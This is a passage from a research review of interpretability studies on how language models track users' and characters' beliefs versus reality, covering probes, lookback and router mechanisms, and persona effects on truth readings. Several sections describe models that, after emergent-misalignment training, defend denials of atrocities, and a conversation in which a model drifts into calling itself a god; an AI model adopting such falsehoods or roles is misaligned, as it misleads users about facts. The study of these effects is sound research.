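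This result bears only indirectly on Noor's case. The probabilities are beliefs about which state an agent is in, whereas the protagonist label concerns what an agent itself believes. An automaton has no beliefs that could be false, as Noor's belief about the milk can be. The result does show that training on prediction alone can lead a network to represent each agent in a separate place. Ehrlich and colleagues also found that this separation can break down when the sequence groups different actions together, as ordinary prose often does. They leave language models to future work.

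### False beliefs that users state

Much of the evidence about users' beliefs comes from models' answers rather than their activations, so it also covers closed models. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on claims about the real world. The user states a belief and asks about it: "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The options are yes, no and undeterminable, and the right answer is yes whether or not p is true. When p was false, the models were right 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the same kind of question was about a third person's false belief.

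The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of users' true beliefs and 64.4% of their false ones. DeepSeek R1 confirmed over 90% of the true beliefs but only 14.4% of the false ones, below the 33% expected from random guessing. According to Science Media Centre Spain's summary of the study, the newest models judged whether claims were true with over 90% accuracy, so ignorance of the facts doesn't explain these drops.

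Accuracy falls more when the false belief is the user's than when it is a third person's, which suggests that the conversation matters. Leakage, in which the falsity of p affects the answer about the user's belief, doesn't easily explain this difference, because it should lower accuracy on third-person beliefs about as much. Developers train chatbots to correct users who are wrong, and "Do I believe that p?" is an odd question, so a chatbot may treat it as "Should I believe that p?" The test can't distinguish a model that fails to represent the user's belief from one that represents it but tends not to answer yes. Since yes is always correct, a model that agreed to everything would score 100%. A fairer test would add cases where the user asks about a belief they have just denied holding.

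A retest supports the idea that wording has a large effect. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) put the first-person questions to ten models, varied the verb, and measured the gap in accuracy between 500 true and 500 false claims. Averaged over the models, the gap ranged from 50 percentage points in favour of true claims to 14 in favour of false ones, depending on the wording. With denials such as "I don't believe that p", the gap vanished or reversed. This would be expected if models are reluctant to confirm mistakes, because somebody who doesn't believe a false claim isn't making a mistake. The weakness that Suzgun and colleagues found persisted in 2026, but its size depends so much on the verb that no single figure measures how well models track what users believe.

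A model's wrong answers about a character's belief are poor evidence that the belief is missing from its activations. Without steering, Mistral answered only a third of the questions about mistaken characters correctly, but probes on some of its attention heads identified those characters' beliefs over 80% of the time.

### Truth in a story and belief in the network

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the oracle probes that some of the network's representations "reflect its own belief status based on the full information provided". Bortoletto and colleagues also treat the oracle's beliefs as the model's own.

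But the oracle label marks what is true in an invented story, and a reader can follow the story without believing that the pitcher exists. An oracle probe can't show whether a network keeps the story separate from its own beliefs, because every test sentence is about the story that precedes it. A network would get the same score whether it treated the stories as reports of real events, treated them as fiction, or had no beliefs at all.

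The oracle label also fits the coworker's belief in all four rows of the table, because the coworker made the swap and presumably knows what is in the pitcher. A further event would separate the coworker's belief from the onlooker's. If the milk drained out through a crack without the coworker noticing, the coworker, unlike the onlooker, would still believe that the pitcher contained almond milk.

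The result for Pythia-70M is another reason for caution. A probe can give the oracle label using only whether the sentence names the last thing that went into the pitcher, and a very small network can keep track of that. A defender of Zhu and colleagues could answer that simple beliefs are still beliefs, and that Mistral's errors show which state determines its answers. Mistral mostly answered questions about Noor with the facts, so these seem to be its default, as one's own beliefs should be. But they are the facts of the story, so the default may be the narrator's view rather than the network's own.

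A test with real-world facts would give the network something to believe or disbelieve. For example, a story could say that the Australian parliament moves the capital to Sydney while Noor is at sea, and that a garbled radio message leads her to think it has moved to Melbourne.

| Sentence | The world | The story | Noor's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | true | false | false |
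| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | true | false |
| Melbourne is the capital of Australia | false | false | true |

The stories about milk have nothing that corresponds to the column for the world. An oracle probe trained on them should mark Sydney as true here. If a different direction marks Canberra as true at the same point in the text, the network represents facts about the world separately from facts in the story, and the oracle probe has been tracking the facts in the story. The story can omit Canberra, so that matching words could not produce this result and the information would have to come from the weights. The story should make clear that it is fiction, because a capital can move and the network might otherwise reasonably treat the text as news.

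The network can also be wrong about real facts. If a small model answers ordinary questions as if Sydney were the capital of Australia, a probe for its own belief should reproduce that mistake.

Suzgun and colleagues used claims about the real world, so no fiction is needed. A user can believe or deny either a true claim or a false one, which gives four cases with the same structure as Noor's. Researchers could probe an open model for both the fact and the user's belief. No story would make "Sydney is the capital" true, so if the fact probe gave a reading of "true", the cause would have to be the user's influence, a mistake stored in the weights, or a faulty probe. Testing the same claim without a user would help to tell which.

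## How a model selects whose belief to report

A probe can read Noor's belief about the milk from a network's activations, but this doesn't explain how the network answers "oat milk" when asked about Noor and "almond milk" when asked about the pitcher. Three groups of researchers have traced this step by intervening on activations. Their results also bear on which beliefs are the network's own. If a network has to select reality the same way it selects Noor's view, reality may be just one more standpoint it can report.

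### Looking up what Bob knows

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories in which two people each fill an opaque container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does unless the story says so. Bob therefore believes that the bottle contains beer, but when the model is asked what he believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown". The prompt explains these rules. Most of the results come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. The paper also studies Llama-3.1-405B, which exceeds the usual limit of about 70 billion weights.

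As the network processes the story, it labels each character, container and drink with an *ordering ID*, a pattern in the activations that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. At the word "beer", the network stores copies of the IDs for Bob and the bottle with the ID for the beer, which binds the three.

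When the question names Bob and the bottle, the network copies their IDs to the last position in the prompt. Attention heads at that position find the earlier word with matching IDs, "beer", and bring back the information stored alongside them. Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback*. The IDs at the last position are the *pointer*, the matching IDs at "beer" are the *address*, and the information brought back is the *payload*.

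Attention heads can do this because the weight they give to an earlier word depends on how well two vectors match. A head computes a query vector q from the activations at the current position and a key vector k from those at each earlier position. Leaving out a scaling constant,

weight ∝ exp(q · k)

In a simplified example, 1 stands for "first" and −1 for "second". The query is the pointer, and the key is the address. Each pair of numbers gives the character's ID and then the container's.

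| Question about | Pointer | Match with "beer", address (1, 1) | Match with "coffee", address (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and the bottle | (1, 1) | 2 | −2 |
| Carla and the cup | (−1, −1) | −2 | 2 |
| Bob and the cup | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

For the question about Bob and the bottle, "beer" gets e² / (e² + e⁻²), or 98%, of the two drinks' combined weight. For the question about Bob and the cup, the two drinks match equally well, which is correct because Bob has no belief about the cup.

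The payload at "beer" is the word's ordering ID, which means roughly "the first drink", rather than the word itself. The network then uses this ID in another lookback to fetch the word. Prakash and colleagues tested this with an interchange intervention, copying activations at the final colon of the prompt from a source story into a base story. In the base story, the question is about Carla's cup and the answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the source story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. If the copied activations contain the word, the answer should change to "tea". If they contain only the ordering ID, the network should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Copying after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases, while copying between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer".

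Another experiment tested whether the pointer and the address are copied from the same IDs. When Prakash and colleagues changed the IDs where the characters and containers first appear, the pointer and the address both changed, so they still matched and the model's answer mostly stayed the same. When the researchers also froze the activations at the drink tokens, the address kept the old IDs while the pointer got the new ones, and the model named the other drink.

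Prakash and colleagues suggest that lookbacks are useful because a network processes a story before it has any information about the question. The network can leave labelled information at the words where it arises and fetch it if it is needed to answer a question, which takes less work than preparing an answer to every possible question.

The model uses a further lookback to account for what a character can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer about the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story with this addition into one without it. The answer changed when they copied activations at the sentence about who can see whom in layers 10 to 23, or at the question after layer 31. In the layers between, it changed only when they copied both. This fits a lookback, which works only if the pointer matches the address.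 The payload seems to be Carla's ordering ID, which would let the network find the drink bound to her, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

Prakash and colleagues found preliminary evidence that the model uses the same mechanism on BigToM, the collection that Noor's story comes from. In one case the answer was "almond milk", the second of two kinds of milk. When they copied in activations from an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", was the first of two options, the model answered "oat milk", the first kind of milk.

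The restaurant stories show how a network finds what a character knows, but they contain no false beliefs. Bob is either right about what a container holds or has no belief about it, and no question asks what is really inside. To see how a network separates a false belief from reality, researchers need a text in which the correct answer about an object depends on whether the question is about a character's belief or about reality.

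### Two colours for one cup

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The text then continued with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is", and the model supplied a colour. The first two sentences came in random order, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. The main results come from base models with 7 and 14 billion weights, which were first given a few worked examples in other wordings. Without these examples, the models tended to get questions about reality wrong by giving the most recent colour.

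Steele and colleagues began with the colour words. They searched for a small set of directions such that copying only the part of the activations along these directions from another text would change the answer to that text's colour. If P is the operation that keeps this part of a vector and I leaves a vector unchanged, the new activations are

h_new = P · h_source + (I − P) · h_base

For example, if P keeps only the first of two numbers, a source of (−2, 7) and a base of (3, 5) give (−2, 5).

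They searched for directions that control the answer about Anna's belief, then used the same directions on the answer about reality, and the other way round. The score for transfer is roughly

transfer = (effect on the other question − effect of random directions) / (effect on the original question − effect of random directions)

It was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B. With materials in place of colours, it was 0.94 in the Qwen model. These networks therefore encode Anna's blue and the real red in nearly the same way, in what Steele and colleagues call a *value slot*. Despite the word "slot", the network can hold both colours at once, because "blue" and "red" are separate words with separate activations that share the same set of directions.

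The choice between the two colours depends on the last word of the question. The models usually complete "The cup is" with "red". Steele and colleagues took another text about a belief involving a different object and colour, such as Ben's belief that a bowl is green. They copied a small part of the activations from the end of this text to the end of "The cup is". The answer should change to "green" if the copied part carried a colour, or to "blue", the colour in Anna's belief, if it carried only whose view to report.

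| Question about the cup | Source of the copied part | Answer before | Answer if a colour is copied | Answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cup is" | Ben's belief in a green bowl | red | green | blue |
| "Anna thinks the cup is" | a bowl that is really green | blue | green | red |

The answer always changed as shown in the last column, and never to the colour of the other object. Steele and colleagues call the copied part a *router*. Theories of decoupling lead us to expect such a component, which marks whose content to use but holds none of that content itself.

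The models use separate routers for belief and reality. Substituting either router for the other produced at most 16% of the correct router's effect in the main models and 20% in an instruction-tuned Qwen model. Before testing the other two model families, Steele and colleagues had set 30% as the upper limit for evidence of separate routers. The two routers' sets of directions are also nearly perpendicular.

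A search like this can find directions that change the answer when researchers write to them but that the network doesn't normally use. To check for this, Steele and colleagues removed each router from ordinary runs, without copying anything in. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after each removal.

| Model | Anna's belief, without the belief router | Reality, without the reality router |
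|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.956 → 0.000 | 1.000 → 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 → 0.00 | 0.77 → 0.02 |

Removing the correct router moved the answers towards the other standpoint's colour. Removing random directions, or the wrong router, made little difference. The networks therefore use these routers, although the evidence is weaker for the Qwen model because it was only modestly accurate before the removal.

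In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word distinguished with perfect accuracy, in every layer from 1 to 28, whether the colour came from Anna's belief or from reality. But the value slot at the same word does not select the standpoint, because its directions control answers about belief and reality almost equally well. The probe result alone could therefore mislead a researcher into concluding that the network stores the colour with a tag at that word and uses that tag to select an answer.

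Other directions at the colour word might still use the tag. A lookback needs an address, which could be the tag, for the router's pointer to match. Steele and colleagues think their router may be close to the pointer in Prakash and colleagues' account, but establishing this would require intervening on the queries and keys of the attention heads.

They connect the two accounts in another way. The text can state a belief or leave the model to infer it, as when Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases, while adding a sentence about who saw what hardly changed stated beliefs. Yet in base models, directions that control a stated belief also control an inferred one, and vice versa, with at least 74% of their original effect. A lookback and a direct statement would then be two ways of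 filling the value slot.

A model's ability to infer a belief from what a character saw depends on the model's size. Three models with about 3 billion weights did this unreliably or just followed the order of the sentences, while three with 7 billion did it well. According to Steele and colleagues, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that this ability grew similarly with size across 41 open models.

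One of Steele and colleagues' controls failed. Copying a belief router into a question that was already about a belief should change nothing, but in Qwen it partly disrupted the answers. They attribute this to slight differences between the copied activations and those the network would normally have at that point.

### Paintings, hypotheticals and yesterday

A cup may be blue in reality but green in a painting, red yesterday, and brown in a hypothetical. In the companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues tested whether a network needs a separate kind of router for each of these contexts. They searched for directions that select the colour in one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied them unchanged to beliefs, fiction and the past.

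Steele and colleagues scored how well directions trained on one kind of context worked on another, from 0 for random directions to 1 for directions trained on the same kind of context. For instance, if random directions change 37% of the answers, directions from another context 83%, and directions from the same context 100%, the score is (0.83 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.73. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.73, Pythia-2.8b 0.89 and Falcon3-3B 0.71, all above the threshold of 0.7 that they had fixed in advance for calling the mechanism shared. Directions trained on the past even worked for the future, but those trained on paintings transferred less well.

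Belief did not stand out among these contexts. A probe that distinguished belief from reality worked about as well on hypotheticals as on other unrelated contexts. The models may still treat belief and tense differently in some respects, because none of the texts tested whether a model can swap one description for another inside a belief, such as "Anna's cup" for "her aunt's old cup".

Steele and colleagues argue that the sharing is compatible with separate routers for belief and reality, because beliefs, paintings and hypotheticals are all departures from reality and share a way of being marked as departures, whereas reality is the default. It remains open whether a direct comparison of two departures, such as a belief and a painting, would show separate routers.

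Contexts can also contain other contexts, as in "Alice used to believe the cup was blue". For this past belief, the models reused the value slot but used a new router, which did not work for Alice's present belief. They did the same for a painting of a photograph and for a painting inside somebody's belief. Reusing the slot could let a network handle many speakers and many levels of belief without a new way of storing colours for each.

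Steele and colleagues also tried the difference in means, which works well for steering judgements of truth. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying along this direction made the model give the painting's colour 58% of the time, the same as copying along a random direction. Copying along a single trained direction did so 88% of the time, and copying along four trained directions together did so every time. Failure to steer a model with a difference in means is therefore weak evidence that the network has no such selector.

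Another experiment tested whether a model reasons with the same colour it reports. The text said that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing one set of directions changed the reported colour every time but never the recipient. Changing another set changed the recipient every time and the reported colour 32% of the time. The separation was less clear in Falcon3-3B, where changing the directions for the reported colour also changed the recipient in about half the cases.

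This complicates the search for a network's own beliefs. Theories of pretence imply that a belief should be available to guide inference. If researchers make a model call a blue cup red while it still sends the cup to Anna, they have changed its report but not the state it reasons from. But the experiment used only one rule and one kind of text, and a search aimed only at changing the reported colour may favour directions that affect nothing else.

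### Keeping a fact after someone denies it

In the texts about Anna, a model can learn that the cup is red only from the text itself. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, tested facts that models learn in training. The study was run by their system of AI agents, also called Mechanist, which designs and runs experiments on other models. The study used three kinds of question, shown here with the paper's own example.

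| Name in the paper | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | The 2026 World Cup final is held in | New Jersey |
| Personal belief | James believes the final is held in Los Angeles. In reality, it is held in | New Jersey |
| Attributed belief | James believes the final is held in Los Angeles. James thinks it is held in | Los Angeles |

The label "personal belief" is confusing because it is meant to refer to the model's belief, not James's. The right answer is the fact rather than what James believes. The question measures whether the model still answers with the fact after the text has mentioned a conflicting belief. Since the question is about reality, a right answer doesn't show that the model believes it.

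The study looked for attention heads that matter for one kind of question but not the others, then switched them off. The model got a question right if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Pythia-1B | Keeps the fact | Reports the other person's belief |
|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| One head in layer 4 off | 0.71 | 0.34 |
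| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 off | 0.21 | 1.00 |

Without the three heads, the model preferred James's answer on about four out of five questions about reality. Switching off random heads had little effect, and the model's general ability to predict text hardly changed in either case. The three heads seem to keep a competing answer in the text from overriding a fact. They don't seem to store the facts, because the search excluded heads that matter strongly for plain questions.

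Strengthening the heads also improved the model's answers. When the text said that James believes malaria is treated with antibiotics, strengthening the fact-keeping heads helped the model give the right treatment. When it said that the speaker believes hydrogen has atomic number 3, strengthening the other head changed the answer about the speaker's belief from 1 to 3. Strengthening the heads that suited each question raised overall accuracy by 8.8 percentage points in Pythia-1B, compared with 3.1 for a hint in the prompt.

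OLMo-1B showed a similar division, with one head for the other person's belief and three for the fact. In Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B, the study again found one head for the other person's belief but needed 25 for the fact. The companion paper by Steele and colleagues also found that, in each of its three models, the main heads that wrote the painting's colour to the output did not overlap with those that wrote the real colour.

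The single head in layer 4 may have little to do with belief. Los Angeles is the only place in the text, so a head could report what James thinks just by copying a recent answer. One of Steele and colleagues' models with 3 billion weights was right 94% of the time about what one character thinks another believes when the text contained only one colour, but only 28% of the time when it had two to choose from. To separate copying from attribution, Wang and colleagues could add a second person, Mary, who thinks the final is in Chicago, and ask what each of them thinks.

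Copying would also explain the order in which Pythia-1B learned the two tasks. After 2,000 steps of training, it could already report a stated belief well, but it learned to keep to the fact later and more gradually. Rivière and colleagues found the opposite order, with facts learned before false beliefs. But in their passages a model has to infer the false belief from what someone missed, while in the texts about James it can copy the belief from the previous sentence.

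Closed models made the opposite mistake in a multiple-choice version of the test. GPT-5.4 always reported the fact correctly but reported the other person's belief correctly only 49% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.6% on the fact and 55% on the belief, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 69%. Wang and colleagues compare this to egocentric interference in people, whose own knowledge affects what they think others believe. Their explanation in terms of separate heads is based only on the open models.

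Independent replication matters more than usual here because AI agents ran the experiments. When the same system reproduced published studies, human experts gave its experimental design an average score of 83%.

### Is reality the network's standpoint?

On one reading of these results, the network reports reality by default and needs a router only to report something else. Without a named standpoint, Steele and colleagues' models gave the real colour 75% to 100% of the time. Models' mistakes also often favour reality. Base models with up to 32 billion weights tended to give the true colour when asked what one character thinks another believes. In texts where somebody might believe the cup is blue but actually believes it is red, models put between 40% and 96% of the probability on red. Closed models stated the fact when the question was about James. The network marks departures from reality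 in a shared way, but seems not to mark reality itself. This is roughly what we would expect if a network's own beliefs were unmarked and free to guide its answers.

On the other reading, reality is one more frame that the network has to select. Reality has its own router, and removing that router did as much damage as removing the one for Anna's belief. If reality were an unmarked default, it should have survived this. Pythia-1B needs dedicated heads to keep a fact it has learned, and without them it mostly reports the belief just mentioned in the text. The tendency to answer "red" to "The cup is" might also reflect the narrator's view rather than the network's own.

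The damage from removing the reality router is the best evidence for the second reading, but it was measured on questions that began with "In fact". Because that phrase specifies a standpoint, a network may use a router for these questions even if it needs none for a plain one. The worked examples at the start of each text may also have led the models to treat the two kinds of question as a pair. A better test would be to remove the reality router while the model completes "The cup is". If the answer is still "red", the default needs no router. If it changes to "blue", the network was selecting reality even though the question didn't mention it.

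So far, there is better evidence for a default in the models' answers than for one in their mechanism. Steele and colleagues found a slight sign of the default in the routers of the Qwen models, where the belief router could substitute for the reality router to a small degree, but the reality router could hardly substitute for the belief router. Mistral and OLMo-2 showed no such difference, so they treat the default as a pattern in behaviour rather than a general feature of how the networks are built.

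These findings all come from small models and simple texts. Steele and colleagues' main results cover models with 7 and 14 billion weights, most of the companion paper covers models with about 3 billion, and the heads Wang and colleagues describe in most detail are in a model with 1 billion. The texts have a few colours, fixed sentence patterns and usually one belief. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) applies similar interventions to larger models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, and separates out questions a model could answer by a shortcut, such as those where the right answer matches the actual state of things. Larger models may use the same mechanisms, or they may spread the computation over more heads, as the fact-keeping heads of Pythia and OLMo suggest.

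Researchers also need to test whether the same router handles both what the text stipulates as real and what the network learned in training. In the texts about cups, the reality router might only find the sentence that begins "In reality", which would make it a router for the narrator's claims. The prompt about James and the World Cup has no such sentence, so the fact has to come from the weights. Researchers could copy the reality router from the cup texts into "James thinks the final is held in". If the answer changes to New Jersey, one router serves both kinds of reality. If it remains Los Angeles, the router may select only a claim in the text, and the network would need some other way to reach the facts it has learned.

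## Whether truth readings change when a model plays a role

A language model that speaks as Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Physicists abandoned the aether early in the twentieth century, and a capable model gives the modern answer when it isn't playing a role. Role-play therefore creates a conflict between a fact the network learned in training and a belief the speaker sincerely holds, which a story about a painted cup cannot do.

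If a truth reading is the network's own belief, the reading for "The luminiferous aether transmits light" should stay at false while the model plays Darwin. People who see the network as a simulator expect the reading to change to true, because they think it belongs to whoever is speaking. Testing the aether claim alone can't show which view is right, because a page about Victorian England might shift the reading of any sentence that follows it, so researchers also need to test false claims that Darwin would have rejected.

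### What Darwin accepted and what he rejected

Sturgeon and colleagues sorted claims by whether they are true today and whether the character would have accepted them:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

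The most important comparison is between the two false claims. A probe that tracks the facts should give similar readings for both whoever is speaking, while a probe that tracks the speaker's beliefs should separate them when the model plays Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues used historical figures because nobody can say exactly what an invented character like Voldemort believes. They had 120 statements of each kind for each of 15 personas, ten of them real people such as Marie Curie and Machiavelli and five types such as an Athenian chronicler. Most of the results come from Llama 3.3 70B, with a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, as a check.

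They created the personas in several ways. One was a *system prompt*, an instruction placed before the conversation, which described the character's period, manner and limits of knowledge. Another was to include up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life in the prompt without naming the person. They also tried light fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on 300 replies in character. The most thorough method, *character training*, starts from a written account of the character's outlook. It trains the model to prefer replies that fit this account over its usual ones, then trains it on the character's self-descriptions.

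Sturgeon and colleagues found that Llama, when asked, identified itself as the character every time with the system prompt, 98% of the time after light fine-tuning, and about half the time with 32 biographical facts. So if the truth readings hardly change under a system prompt, it is not because the model failed to take the role.

The probe came from Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each test statement in the user's turn, read the activations at its end, and calculated

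protection gap = change for false claims the persona accepts − change for false claims the persona rejects

Suppose that playing Darwin lowers the probe's total by 1 for the aether claim and by 2 for the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. The gap is then −1 − (−2) = 1, which is positive because the total fell less for the aether claim. At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.93 for light fine-tuning, 0.46 for the 32 facts and 0.56 for character training. It was positive for all 15 personas in the first three cases and for 14 of them after character training.

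The readings thus depend on who is speaking, but a persona's false beliefs still get lower readings than its true ones. On a scale where 0 is the average reading of false statements and 1 the average of true ones, light fine-tuning raised the reading of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims that the persona accepts. The false beliefs must have started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement, perhaps because so many old books state them as fact.

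The prompts and light fine-tuning also barely changed the readings of modern truths that the persona would have rejected, relative to truths the persona would have accepted. If the network had adopted Darwin's beliefs, its truth reading should have fallen for continental drift as well as risen for the aether.

It is less clear how much of the gap depends on the particular persona. When Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the 32 facts about a persona with facts about the other personas, the gap in Llama fell only from 0.88 to 0.67. In Qwen, only the matching facts produced a positive gap. But the Llama figures for this control come from layer 30, where, in a separate check, a probe trained on plain text failed to separate true from false statements in chat format. The Qwen result is therefore the better evidence that the persona matters.

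### How firmly a model holds a claim

Probe readings are only one way to test whether a model has taken on a belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) proposed three tests of what they call belief depth and applied them to false claims they had planted in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A deeply held claim should affect tasks that never mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance. It should survive scrutiny, including four rounds of debate with a second model that argues against it. Its activations should also resemble those of claims the model learned in the ordinary way.

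A model can have some of these properties without the others. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when they asked for the errors in a text that stated it.

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted the first two tests to personas. They had the model assert a claim in character, and then the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

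For comparison, the researchers ran similar tests on models with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. These models were trained on harmful medical advice. The false claims in the tests covered 13 subjects and included denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. The table gives the results for Llama.

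| Training | Rise in truth reading | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After light fine-tuning, the model playing Darwin withdrew the claim about the aether, explaining that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The instructions describe Darwin as modest and inclined to hedge, but this does not seem to fully explain the withdrawal. A merely modest character would also have withdrawn many true claims, whereas the fine-tuned models defended claims that were both true and acceptable to the persona 65% of the time. They almost never defended false claims that the persona would have rejected. The models seem slightly more likely to defend a false claim if the persona would have believed it, but the claim's falsity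 seems to have a much larger effect.

The rises in the table's second column are not quite comparable, because the figure for character training is a protection gap at layer 30, while the other two are plain increases. At layer 56, with a probe retrained on each model, the gap was 0.20 after character training and close to zero after light fine-tuning, so character training still ranks above light fine-tuning. Character training also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. The same training changed Qwen's readings about half as much.

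The result for emergent misalignment is the most surprising, because training on medical advice changed readings about history. The 0.28 rise is an average for claims that deny or excuse atrocities, and the rise for ordinary false facts was only 0.01. The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast with role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model to play Ada Lovelace on the same number of examples, about 7,000, and its readings rose by 0.17 and it defended 3% of its false claims. With the same training settings, the misaligned model's readings rose by 0.44 and it defended 46%. They suggest that ordinary role-play selects a character the network already contains, whereas emergent misalignment changes how the network represents the world.

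The challenge test supports this less well than the probe does. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates on every subject, including harmless ones where the truth readings had barely moved, so training on bad advice may have made them more likely to defend falsehoods in general. A model can defend a claim because it is committed to it, or because its training examples never showed anyone backing down.

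### Readings that reverse during a conversation

A system prompt assigns a role in advance. In an ordinary conversation, a model can slip into a role gradually, and here the truth readings change much more. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". If φ is the probe's total for a question q with a given answer, the margin is

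margin = sum over questions of [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

One example question is "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" If the probe gives "No" a total of 2 and "Yes" a total of −3, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these totals to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe now marks the wrong answers as true.

Lampinen and colleagues could produce a negative margin in three exchanges. The user announced that it was opposite day, the model agreed to give the opposite of every real answer, and two examples followed. The probe then scored wrong answers above right ones on science questions outside its training data. Nobody playing opposite day believes the wrong answers, so the probe must have been tracking something like which answer the situation called for. To separate this from factual truth, they trained a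 new probe on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day instruction, always labelled by the facts, so that it had to find a direction that follows the facts even when the game requires the model to say the opposite.

They then replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model comes to speak of itself as conscious. In the other, it expounds the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. On the subject of each conversation the margin turned negative, even with the new probe, while the readings for general facts stayed roughly where they were. The model's answers followed the same pattern:

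| Questions | Right answers with no conversation | Right answers after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% (both conversations) |
| Its own consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The questions about consciousness are a doubtful test because they treat it as a fact that the model has no experiences. The questions about chakras are a better test. Gemma had not written its own lines in the replayed conversations, but this made little difference, since the readings also reversed when Lampinen and colleagues had Gemma write its own lines in the conversation about consciousness.

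Two further experiments suggest that the readings follow the role. In one, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. In the other, the model told a story at the user's request, about either a civilisation inside the sun or a language model that becomes conscious. The stories contained many false claims, but the sun story hardly changed the readings, and the story about a conscious model changed them far less than the conversations had. A storyteller doesn't have to believe the story, whereas the speaker in the chakra conversation presents every claim as sincere.

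The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one. Larger models may therefore be more prone to them, but results from three sizes of one open model are not enough to draw conclusions about the strongest closed systems.

### A persona in one line

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) used the shortest roles in these studies, which were also among the most effective: "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican". They worked mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained truth probes with no persona on several thousand uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia articles, and did not change the probes afterwards. One probe used all the activations, another used only eight automatically extracted features, and a third was built from the activations for words like "accurate"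 and "mistaken".

They applied these probes to 360 political claims on 12 topics, including climate change, election fraud and the COVID-19 pandemic. They expected liberals to accept half of the claims and conservatives to accept the other half. With no persona, the probe on all activations gave the liberal claims a median 86% probability of being true. The liberal persona raised this to 98%, and the conservative persona lowered it to well below 50%. The readings from the other two probes also fell below 50% with the conservative persona.

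Claims that conservatives tend to accept moved the other way, though many read as false even under the conservative persona. This matches what the model wrote, since it rarely denied climate change even when speaking as a conservative. Accuracy on ordinary facts stayed high under both personas, except that the eight-feature probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one. Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven more open models of 4 to 70 billion weights and generally found the same pattern.

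They think the instruction rearranges the relations between the network's concepts. From pairs of opposite words, they built one direction from conservative to liberal and another from bad to good, and measured where about 9,500 common words fell on each. Without an instruction, the words' positions on the two directions were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), while under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79). The rearrangement also affected the model's judgements. Steering along one direction had a stronger effect on ratings along another under the persona where the two directions lay closer together.

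### Why a prompt moves some readings and not others

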